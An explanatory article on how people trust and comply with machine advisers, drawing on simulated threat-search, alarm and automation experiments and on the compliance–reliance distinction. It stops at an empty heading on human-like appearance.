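# Trust and compliance in human–machine collaboration

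## Machine partners and what it means to trust one

Researchers study trust in human–machine collaboration to understand how people decide whether to act on information and advice from a machine they work with. They draw on human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems), robotics and organisational psychology, and study machines ranging from autopilots and alarms to robots and AI advisers. The practical concern is that people sometimes follow machines that are wrong and reject advice that is correct. Researchers usually explain both errors in terms of trust, but they define the word in different ways. A person's opinion of a machine also does not always indicate whether they will follow its advice, or whether that decision will be right.

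### A robot scout

*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyses three experiments in which a person searches a series of simulated buildings, some of which contain a threat, with a robot as a scout. The robot enters each building first, with a camera, a microphone and sensors for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It uses the sensor readings, which are sometimes wrong, to recommend whether to put on protective gear, and the person then chooses. The gear always neutralises a threat, but putting it on causes a short delay. Anyone who meets a threat without it dies in the simulation, which means a time penalty much longer than the delay.

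The experiments varied the length of the search and the quality of the robot. In one, 198 online participants searched three sets of eight buildings, some with a robot that was never wrong and some with a robot that was right 80% of the time. In another, 53 cadets at West Point searched eight sets of 15 buildings, with a different robot each time. The remaining 148 participants, also online, searched 45 buildings with a robot that made the same mistakes in the same order for everyone.

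Much of the older research concerned a different arrangement, in which an operator supervises an automatic controller. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and described reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, which they acknowledged was a simplification. In one of their examples, a simulated pasteurisation plant, the operator could run a pump by hand or delegate it to a controller. In the building search, the robot and the person do separate jobs. The robot scans while the person searches, and the person can accept or refuse each recommendation without switching the robot off. Unlike the person, the robot has also been inside the building.

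The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) makes a similar distinction. When designers allocate fixed functions to a machine, it is enough to ask whether people use it. But members of a team lack complete control over one another, so their coordination has to come from how they interact. People may also distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have. If the robot recommends gear for a building that looks empty, a person in the doorway cannot tell whether its chemical sensor has detected something invisible or is faulty. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, add that robots with some autonomy can respond to situations their designers never anticipated, which makes trust in them harder to understand than trust in pre-programmed automation. Researchers disagree on whether any of this makes a machine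 a teammate, but it can be a partner in the weaker sense used here either way.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A robot of this kind can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A *hit* is a warning about a threat that is really there. A *miss* is an all-clear for a building that contains a threat, and a *false alarm* is a warning about a building that contains none. The remaining case, a correct all-clear, often goes by the name "correct rejection". The consequences depend on what the person does:

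| Recommendation | Building | Name | Person follows | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear gear | Threat | Hit | Short delay, threat neutralised | Virtual death |
| Wear gear | No threat | False alarm | Short delay for nothing | No loss |
| Go without | Threat | Miss | Virtual death | Short delay, threat neutralised |
| Go without | No threat | Correct all-clear | No loss | Short delay for nothing |

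A single reliability figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose, for illustration, that putting on gear takes 10 seconds and a virtual death adds a 300-second delay. A robot that is right 80% of the time makes about five mistakes in 24 buildings. A person who follows every recommendation loses 50 seconds if all five are false alarms and 1,500 seconds if all five are misses. Gurney and colleagues make this distinction in the 45-building search, where the robot made two "deadly" mistakes and three "innocuous" ones.

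### Two definitions of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", the definition organisational researchers cite most. The person who trusts (the trustor) expects the trusted party (the trustee) to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the trustee. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, but it is only the willingness to take a risk, and taking the risk is a further step.

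Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system.

That last allowance matters because Mayer and colleagues, who were writing about two people in an organisation, restrict trust to a party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Meteorologists do not change this, since they control nothing and only supply data about what is likely. A robot scout looks like a meteorologist in this respect, because it supplies data about a danger that it did not create and cannot remove. On a strict reading, a person who doubts the robot only has a view about risk. Lee and See's definition avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer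 it for machines.

The two definitions also place trust at different points on the way to action. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) illustrates the difference with a driver who sincerely claims to trust a car navigation system's route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. The claim expresses an attitude, which is what Lee and See mean by trust, and the choice of road expresses an intention, which is what Mayer means by it. In Wisniewski and colleagues' account, people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive in the situation, and this makes them willing or unwilling to depend on the machine. They keep the word "trust" for the intention and call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Most writing on automation follows Lee and See instead, using "trust" for the attitude and "trustworthiness" for how far the machine deserves it on a given task.

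### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed grounds for trusting someone to three:

- *Ability* is the set of skills that lets the trustee be effective in a particular domain. An excellent analyst may be hopeless with customers, so a question about trust always needs completing: "trust them to do what?"
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do them good, profit aside. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
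- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone falls short of it. A boss who punishes every bearer of bad news is entirely predictable, and nobody will risk bringing him any.

Each can vary without the others, and the lack of any one can undermine trust. A kind mentor who does not understand the company may harm a protégé's career.

For machines, Lee and See match these with performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done so far. In the search, that means how often the robot has been right and which mistakes it has made. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. This includes, for example, which threats the robot's sensors can detect and how it turns readings into a recommendation. *Purpose* is why someone built the automation and whether people are using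 it within the range its designers intended.

People use what they know about a machine's performance, process or purpose to draw conclusions about the others. Someone who has seen a robot miss two chemical threats may conclude something about its process, namely that the chemical sensor is bad, and stop believing its all-clears in laboratories while still believing them in garages. According to Lee and See, trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, while trust with several can survive a failure. The evidence for this scheme is uneven, though. Lewis and colleagues point out that support for any factor beyond performance has been mostly correlations between questionnaire answers and use. The three categories are a sensible way to sort a person's reasons for trusting a machine, but nobody has shown that they are separate causes of reliance.

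### Can a machine be benevolent?

The concept of ability applies easily to machines. Integrity applies less easily, but it can be understood as whether the machine works by a consistent and acceptable method. Benevolence is the hardest to apply because it means wanting something for somebody. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

In the building search, the designers' intentions went into the score that they used to derive the robot's rule for turning readings into recommendations. They derived the rule with optimisation methods, and because the score counted deaths as well as lost time, the recommendations reflected the searcher's interest in staying alive. If the score had counted only the delay for putting on gear, and left out deaths and the time penalty that a death brings, there would have been no reason for the same robot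 with the same sensors to recommend gear. "Benevolence" can therefore mean how well the objective that the designers chose fits the interests of the person who has to act on the advice. The fit may be poor, for example if the designers were thinking of a commander who wants the street cleared by noon.

This is close to what Lee and See call purpose, but not quite the same. A robot designed for warehouses is being used outside its purpose in a hospital, even if everyone involved wishes the searcher well.

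People may attribute motives to a machine, and Lee and See expect them to do so more as machines gain human features such as speech. A warm voice could make people trust a robot more without making it more trustworthy.

Trust between people is also mutual, unlike trust in a machine, because each person is aware of the other's opinion. Lee and See describe an experiment on this by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, set in the pasteurisation plant. Some participants could delegate the pump to an automatic controller. Others believed they were delegating to another operator, who was really the same controller. Participants delegated more readily to the supposed human when they thought others considered them untrustworthy, but how they thought others saw them had no effect on delegation to the machine. This may be because operators feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when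 the partner is a machine.

Trust in machines can also form in a different order from trust in people. According to one well-known account, people in close relationships first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and only later have faith in them. Muir and Moray found the reverse in an experiment with automation, where faith mattered early. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw how well it worked.

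### From trust to action

Lee and See borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail, and the building search includes an example of each failure.

A machine can be trustworthy without being trusted. Suppose two people work with a robot that is never wrong, so it deserves the same trust from both. One trusts it, but the other doubts it because a different robot sent her into a room full of gas the day before.

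*Trust without the intention to follow.* A searcher believes, correctly, that his robot is right four times in five, but he decides to wear gear in every building regardless of what it reports. This is sensible given the invented figures above. Gear adds 10 seconds, which is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing 300 is greater than 1 in 30. If half the buildings contain threats and the robot is equally accurate about both kinds of building, one all-clear in five is false, so going in without gear after an all-clear loses an average of 60 seconds. He has a fairly high opinion of the robot, but the possible loss is too large for him to rely on it.

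Intention does not always lead to behaviour. Another searcher intends to act on a warning, but she is answering radio messages and walks in without the gear. Lee and See note that workload and lack of time can stop people from using automation that they trust and intend to use.

*Behaviour without trust.* A fourth person thinks the robot is unreliable, but he puts on the gear it recommends because there is no time to check the building any other way. Mayer and colleagues argued that people may likewise cooperate with each other without any trust when they have no alternative or when a powerful manager oversees them both.

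An observer who recorded only the gear would conclude that this last man trusted the robot. Gurney and colleagues caution that trust and compliance do not correspond perfectly. In their data, people's earlier choices predicted compliance better than a questionnaire on their general disposition to trust.

### Misuse and disuse

Whether following the robot was a good idea is a separate question. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the usual names for the two ways of getting it wrong, misuse and disuse. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, which can result in a failure to monitor it or a biased decision. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. In the search, a person who walks unprotected into a building after a miss has followed bad advice, and a person who ignores a hit has rejected good advice.

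Over-reliance on automation and disuse of it both happen outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Forbidding disuse does not reliably end it. Lewis and colleagues report that operators may "creatively disable" automation they distrust when company policy or regulation imposes it.

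One bad outcome does not prove misuse, because even a very good robot will eventually miss something, and the person who believed it may have had good reason to. In Lee and See's account, misuse involves unintentionally violating an assumption the automation depends on, as when a searcher accepts an all-clear for a type of threat that the sensors cannot detect.

Lee and See explain misuse and disuse mainly through *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Too much trust may lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. Wisniewski and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete, because a person can judge the machine accurately and still choose badly by misjudging the situation. Someone who knows exactly how good the robot is, but wrongly believes that nearly every building on the street contains a threat, will keep putting on gear even when the robot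 correctly reports that a building is clear. This person needs to know more about the street, and better information about the robot would not help.

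## Compliance and reliance as two different behaviours

A searcher who puts on gear after every warning from the robot may still refuse to enter a building without it when the robot has raised no alarm. Another may ignore the warnings but readily enter any building where there has been no alarm. Each follows the robot in one situation and overrules it in the other, so a single score for "following the robot" would hide the difference.

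Joachim Meyer gave the two behaviours separate names. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he had students classify items in a simulated production process with the help of an indicator that was either on or off. The students adjusted only partly to the warning's validity and kept responding to warnings that had none. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display merged them with the readings the students were judging. The results pointed to a possible distinction between compliance and reliance, which Meyer developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

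*Compliance* here means acting when a machine gives a warning, and *reliance* means taking no precaution when it gives none. Because "reliance" also has the much wider meaning of letting a machine's work replace one's own judgement, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the narrow sense. Relying on silence frees people for other work. For example, a searcher who relies on the robot's silence can answer her radio instead of sniffing for gas at each door.

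### Why the two kinds of error should have different effects

Suppose the robot sounds an alarm when it detects a danger and otherwise stays silent. There are 1,000 buildings to search, and 100 of them are dangerous. The robot detects 90% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe buildings:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Silence | 10 | 810 | 820 |

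The robot's alarms are right half the time (90 of 180), and its silence is right 98.8% of the time (810 of 820). These figures are its positive and negative predictive values. They differ so much because safe buildings outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. Someone who expects an alarm to be right about half the time and silence to be right almost always has an accurate understanding of this robot.

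If the robot's false-alarm rate rises to 20% of safe buildings, an alarm is right only a third of the time (90 of 270), while silence is still right 98.6% of the time (720 of 730). If it misses 20% of the dangers instead, alarms are right 47% of the time (80 of 170), barely worse than at the original error rates, but the share of buildings that are dangerous when it stays silent doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%. So a person who kept track of the odds would respond to extra false alarms almost entirely by doubting alarms, and to extra misses almost entirely by doubting silence. The response wouldn't be limited to one signal, because each kind of error also makes the other signal slightly less reliable.

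The number of dangerous buildings also affects how often an alarm is right. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the original robot would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 8% of its alarms would be right. People might well conclude that the robot had got worse, though its sensors would be as good as before.

### When a precaution is worth taking

An alarm that is right half the time may or may not justify putting on gear. Call the probability of danger *p*, the cost of the precaution *C* and the loss it prevents *L*. Wearing gear costs *C* whatever is in the building. Going without it costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Gear is therefore the better choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as saying:

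*p* > *C* / *L*

With the earlier figures of 10 seconds for gear and 300 for a virtual death, this gives the same threshold as before, 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Without a robot, the searcher should wear gear everywhere, because 10% of the buildings are dangerous. With the robot, she should wear it after an alarm, when the chance of danger is 50%, and leave it off after silence, when the chance is 1.2%. If she follows the robot, she loses 4,800 seconds over the 1,000 buildings, compared with 10,000 if she always wears gear.

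Changing the costs changes the best policy, even though the robot stays the same:

| Cost of gear | Loss from a death | Threshold | Always wear gear | Follow the robot | Never wear gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 300 s | 3.3% | 10,000 s | **4,800 s** | 30,000 s |
| 10 s | 1,200 s | 0.8% | **10,000 s** | 13,800 s | 120,000 s |
| 200 s | 300 s | 66.7% | 200,000 s | 39,000 s | **30,000 s** |

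In the second row, a death is so serious that even a 1.2% risk is too high, and the searcher should never rely on silence. In the third row, the gear is so slow to put on that she should ignore every alarm, because responding to one would take 200 seconds and save an average of 150. This robot is worth following only when the threshold lies between 1.2% and 50%. Low compliance may therefore be a sensible response to the consequences of each choice, and is by itself little evidence of whether someone has misjudged the machine.

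The rule assumes that gear always works. If it worked only half the time, *L* would be half as large. The rule also assumes that the searcher relies only on the robot, but in many jobs people have evidence of their own. She can look through the window, for example. *Signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, represents her decision with a cutoff for how suspicious a building has to look before she puts on gear. A machine's alarm should make her accept weaker evidence of danger, and its silence should make her require stronger evidence.

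The 1,000 buildings show how far the cutoff should move. A threshold of 1 in 30 corresponds to odds of danger of 1 to 29. With no robot, the odds start at 1 to 9, so she should wear gear unless what she sees lowers them by a factor of more than about 3. After an alarm the odds start at 1 to 1, and what she sees would have to lower them by a factor of 29 before she could leave the gear off. After silence they start at 1 to 81. She should then go in without gear unless what she sees makes danger at least 2.8 times likelier. (This treats her eyes and the robot's sensors as making mistakes independently. If fog blinds them both, the robot's silence adds less.)

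*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how researchers use such cutoffs to measure the two behaviours. They estimate a person's cutoff separately for alarms and for silence, and compare each with its best possible value. A difference indicates too much or too little compliance in the case of alarms, or reliance in the case of silence. This is more informative than counting how often people follow the machine, because it takes into account how serious each kind of error is and what people can see for themselves.

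### What false alarms and misses do to people

According to the arithmetic, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance on silence, but each should have little effect on the other behaviour. Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and watched four gauges with the help of an alert. More misses affected only reliance on silence, while more false alarms appeared to affect both behaviours. But Dixon and Wickens measured the pilots' other work too crudely to establish that false alarms affect both.

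Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore designed an experiment around a more sensitive measure. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which counted as a failure. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. A quarter of the students had no help. The others had an aid that alerted them when it detected a failure, and it was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both faulty aids were right 60% of the time, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

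| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms / false alarms | – | 40 / 0 | 40 / 32 | 8 / 0 |
| Correct silences / misses | – | 40 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 40 / 32 |
| Agreed with a correct alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | – | – | 5% |
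| Response time after a correct alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As predicted, misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect one, and they accepted every correct alarm. But instead of relying on its silence, they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the aid missed, which made their tracking worse.

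False alarms did more harm. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, but they took four times as long as those with the perfect aid, which suggests they checked the gauge first. They were also worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings.

Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error before any failure or alarm had occurred. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. Surprisingly, they still tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect aid. Their average error was 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid, though that difference was not statistically significant. The paper gives average errors of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but these figures are probably swapped, because the paper describes the perfect aid as the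 more helpful of the two. Either way, students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have been watching the gauge when they had no need to.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The constant alarms may simply have distracted people.
- People notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms may have convinced them that the aid was unreliable in general.
- People may have been looking at the gauge early in order to be ready for the next alarm.

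The design makes the last of these hard to rule out. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of its 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds from the start, so a student who glanced at the gauge early in a trial may have been preparing for a very likely alarm rather than doubting the aid's silence. When the aid did stay silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues object that preparation should have made students respond faster, but these students were slower. This suggests that preparing didn't help, though students may still have tried it. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking experiment on simulated unmanned aircraft by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, also found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention away from their other tasks and towards the raw data.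 This supports the observation but doesn't establish why people check the data.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) report that the false-alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance on silence, as the arithmetic predicts. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and also dealt with a signalling system that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for half the participants and mostly misses for the rest. Misses did not affect compliance in either experiment, but the results differ on whether false alarms also affect reliance on silence.

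The gauge experiment does not show that false alarms are generally worse than misses. Each faulty aid made only one kind of mistake, so every alarm from the miss-prone aid was genuine and every silence from the aid prone to false alarms was safe. Most real alarms make both kinds. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-detection experiment in which an AI system that missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time did more damage than the two errors did separately. It also cites an experiment in which misses and false alarms that were equally easy to spot had similar effects on trust, which fits the idea that false alarms do more harm because people notice them. The consequences may also be very different outside the laboratory, since a miss on an automatic train may kill someone, whereas a false alarm may cause unnecessary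 braking.

Error rates in these experiments are also high. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a presentation on automated air transport, calls the rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistic. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, have since studied false alarms and misses in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. People may not react to an alarm that fails once a month as they do to one that fails every minute or two.

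### Does trust carry the effect?

False alarms might reduce compliance by lowering trust, or directly, because people notice that the alarms are usually wrong and stop responding. In the first case, trust is a *mediator*, a step through which the cause has its effect. Researchers test for mediation by checking whether trust ratings statistically account for the link between the machine's errors and people's behaviour.

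Chancey and Handley found that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such mediation between misses and reliance on silence. They had predicted this difference because they thought trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and something is at risk. An alarm interrupts people and makes them choose, whereas they may carry on flying through silence without ever deciding to depend on it. If that is right, some researchers were wrong to suppose that compliance and reliance on silence reflect two kinds of trust, one in alarms and one in silence.

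Chancey and Handley measured Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) separately, and found that individual bases mediated an effect only in the group facing high risk. In that group, beliefs about the system's purpose linked false alarms to compliance, and beliefs about its process linked them to reliance on the system's silence, which false alarms had not affected overall. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) traces these paths back to judgements of performance. That order is plausible, but the experiment varied the system's errors and not the participants' trust, so it can't show that changing someone's trust would change what they do.

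In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation. Their 56 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged as faulty. They could not check whether an alarm was correct. In every group, the alarm system detected 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones, but the share of faulty containers varied from 5% to 80% between groups, so an alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

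Participants judged these percentages fairly well, though they overestimated the lowest and underestimated the two highest. Their estimates predicted how often they responded to alarms (a correlation of 0.65). Trust predicted it less well (0.35) and did not account for the effect of the estimates. Oddly, trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, and higher for the one that was right only 10% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating predictability, since you can depend on an alarm that is nearly always wrong if you do the opposite.

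They conclude that compliance here came from rational consideration of the most efficient strategy. This is only partly right, because participants did use the odds, but those with unreliable alarms did not use them well. Participants gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. Ignoring the moment it takes to click, they should have responded to every alarm that was more likely right than wrong and to none that was more likely wrong. The groups whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time did respond to more than 90% of them. But the other groups responded at roughly the rate at which they thought the alarms were right, a habit known as *probability matching*. When 30% of alarms are right, someone who responds to a random 30% of them will decide correctly 58% of the time, while someone who ignores them all will decide correctly 70% of the time.

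The two experiments may be compatible. Wiczorek and Manzey measured trust with a single rating, and their participants risked losing only part of a small bonus. In the other experiment, individual factors of trust mattered only when the risk was high. No one has yet varied both the trust measure and the level of risk in the same task. An earlier thesis by Chancey (2013), *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, suggested that other variables might predict responses better than trust does, and cautioned against defining trust as a type of behaviour. That caution looks sound, because people can come to comply less with an alarm for reasons that their trust ratings do not capture.

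### Alarms, recommendations and requests

Research outside the field of alarms does not always separate the two terms in the same way. In *Why not both?* (2023), a study of an AI model that helps people predict salaries, Papantonis and Belle use "reliance" for following the model's predictions. An alarm researcher would call some of that compliance. Even within the gauge experiment, compliance covers both agreeing with an alarm and responding to it quickly, and the false-alarm-prone aid reduced the speed of responses far more than the rate of agreement. Compliance rates from two experiments may therefore not be comparable if the machines did different things or the studies counted different behaviour as compliance.

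At least three different things are called compliance. The first is responding to an alarm, which reports a condition and leaves the person to decide what to do. The second is following a recommendation, which names the action, such as the robot scout's "go without". Accepting that advice is compliance in the second sense, though in Meyer's scheme it is closer to reliance. An explicit all-clear and a silence may carry the same information, but the all-clear presents a choice. If Chancey and Handley are right about obvious choices, trust should matter more for the all-clear than for the silence.

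People may follow a recommendation without trust because they lack the time to check it or, as Papantonis and Belle point out, because they lack the background to make an informed decision themselves. They may also agree with a model by coincidence, having relied only on their own knowledge. For example, a searcher who puts on her mask because she smells gas, just as the robot recommends it, has not complied with the robot.

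The third sense is obeying a request. Suppose the robot asks the searcher to move a crate out of its way, or to wait outside for ten minutes while it recharges. The precaution rule doesn't help here, because the request may have nothing to do with any danger to her. She may obey because she believes the robot has a good reason, but she may also obey because her commander told her to do what it asks, because refusing feels awkward, or because moving a crate is no trouble. When she moves the crate, the robot isn't helping her with her own goals and she risks little, so on Lee and See's definition she doesn't need to trust it.

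If a robot asks someone to take a risk, such as removing her mask so that it can hear her better, she may agree because she trusts it or because she feels pressured. The alarm experiments cannot separate the two, because the machine's output always mattered to the participants' own performance and nobody was ordered to obey it. The same ambiguity arises when several robots give the same answer and a person changes hers to match. She may have decided that they are right, or she may not want to be the odd one out. An experimenter could ask her again in private, where agreeing with the robots has no social benefit. If she went back to her first answer, pressure had probably changed it.

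## The psychological constructs behind trust and how well they predict compliance

Two people who work with the same robot and face the same risk may treat its advice quite differently. Psychologists explain such differences with *constructs*, such as trust or self-confidence, which researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from questionnaires or behaviour. Some constructs describe a person before they have met any machine, while others describe what the person thinks of one machine on one task.

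Hoff and Bashir (2015) offered the usual way of ordering them in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, a review of 127 studies. They divide trust into three layers:

- *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or the circumstances. Hoff and Bashir connect it with culture, age, gender and personality.
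- *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances. Some of these lie outside the person, such as the risk and the workload, and others inside, such as mood and confidence in one's own skill.
- *Learned trust* comes from experience. Part of it forms before the person uses the system, from its reputation or from similar machines, and the rest changes as they watch it work.

A searcher might be wary of technology in general, more willing than usual to accept help because she is tired, and impressed by a robot that has been right about six buildings in a row. These layers all contribute to a single level of trust in the robot at that moment.

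### Disposition to trust

Disposition to trust is the construct furthest from the decision to comply. Researchers often measure it with the Disposition to Trust Inventory, which McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar published in 2002. The inventory has 12 statements, such as "most folks keep their promises", and none of them mentions a machine. Three statements cover each of four subjects: whether people generally care about others, whether they are honest, whether professionals are competent, and whether the respondent trusts new acquaintances until given a reason not to. Respondents rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers average the ratings.

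McKnight and colleagues developed a trust inventory to predict whether shoppers would trust an unfamiliar online vendor. To save money, they asked participants how likely they were to buy something or share personal information instead of checking the inventory against real purchases. Gurney and colleagues report that the paper introducing the inventory has more than 6,000 citations, many from research on AI and robots, but they found no publication that validated it for those settings.

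Other scales measure how people view machines. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, discusses two constructs of this kind. *Propensity to trust machines* is a general tendency to use machines or view them favourably. The *perfect automation schema* combines high expectations of machines with all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine should be abandoned after one error. The paper treats both as beliefs that people acquire through experience, distinct from personality.

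It also predicts that such general beliefs should matter most when someone knows nothing about a particular machine and has nothing else to go on. They should lose influence as evidence about the machine accumulates, so in the building search, disposition should have its greatest effect at the first door.

### Perceived ability and intent

Once people know something about a machine, they form beliefs about whether it can do the job and whose interests it serves. These beliefs correspond to what the organisational literature calls ability, benevolence and integrity. A common questionnaire for measuring them, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements about a specific system, such as that it is reliable or deceptive. Researchers can also ask for a numerical estimate, as Wiczorek and Manzey did when they asked people how often an alarm was right.

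The evidence is stronger for ability than for intent. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock et al., 2011) combined 10 correlational and 11 experimental studies. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust. In the experiments, the average difference in trust between conditions was 0.71 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the higher-trust condition above about 76% of people in the other one. The robot's performance mattered most, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered, though few studies had examined them.

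*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: Meta-Analytic Findings* (Kaplan et al., 2023) covered 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI system and the context all predicted trust. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) summarizes this meta-analysis and reports that the person's characteristics had small effects and that the known factors predicted trust in chatbots least well.

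Both meta-analyses cover the factors that affect trust. A factor that raises trust ratings may have no effect on compliance, particularly when the machine's advice is easy to follow or impossible to check.

### Confidence in one's own skill

An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still prefer to do the work herself if she thinks she is better at it. In Lee and Moray's (1994) *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between manual and automatic control. They rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the opposite was true.

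Two people who trust a machine equally can behave differently because their confidence in their own skill differs. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 8 and takes over, while the other rates his at 4 and leaves the controller on. A researcher who measured only trust would predict the same behaviour from both.

Comparing trust in the automation with self-confidence is a sensible way to decide whether to delegate if both ratings are accurate. An operator who would make the right adjustment 70% of the time should delegate to a controller that gets it right 80% of the time. But if she wrongly believes she would be right 90% of the time, she will reject the controller even though she has judged its accuracy correctly. To improve her decision, she would need feedback on her own work.

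The comparison between trust and self-confidence is harder to apply to a partner that gives advice. A searcher can combine the robot's recommendation with what she sees through the window, but she has no manual substitute for a chemical sensor. Her confidence in her own eyes should matter when the threat is a gunman in the hallway, but hardly at all when it is an odourless gas. Measurement is also a problem, because subtracting one rating from the other assumes that a 6 for trust is equivalent to a 6 for self-confidence.

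### Perceived risk and workload

Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of how likely and how serious a loss would be. Researchers ask people to rate it, or vary the possible loss and observe the effect. It concerns the situation, but it can act together with beliefs about the machine. In Chancey and Handley's experiment, individual bases of trust helped explain behaviour only in the group facing high risk. *Explicating the trust process* cites a finding by Alarcon and colleagues that programmers were reluctant to trust code from an unknown source, especially when using it would leave them vulnerable.

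Perceiving more risk does not always make people more careful about relying on a machine. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) recruited 400 people to search for the best setting of two on-screen dials. Each dial had 24 positions, giving 576 combinations, and participants could learn a combination's value only by trying it. They did two searches alone and two with an AI helper that controlled the right-hand dial. The values were points gained for half the participants and points lost for the rest, but everyone had the same task of finding the highest value. Some participants, particularly those trying to limit losses, trusted the helper too much and got worse results. People may be more willing to hand a problem to someone else when they feel they are losing.

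Workload is how much a task demands of a person relative to what they can manage. It is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Hoff and Bashir conclude that people under a high workload often use automation to keep up, regardless of how much they trust it. Trust ratings should therefore predict reliance best when people have time to do the task without the machine, and less well in an emergency, such as when a searcher has two minutes left and is also answering her radio.

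### Human-like appearance

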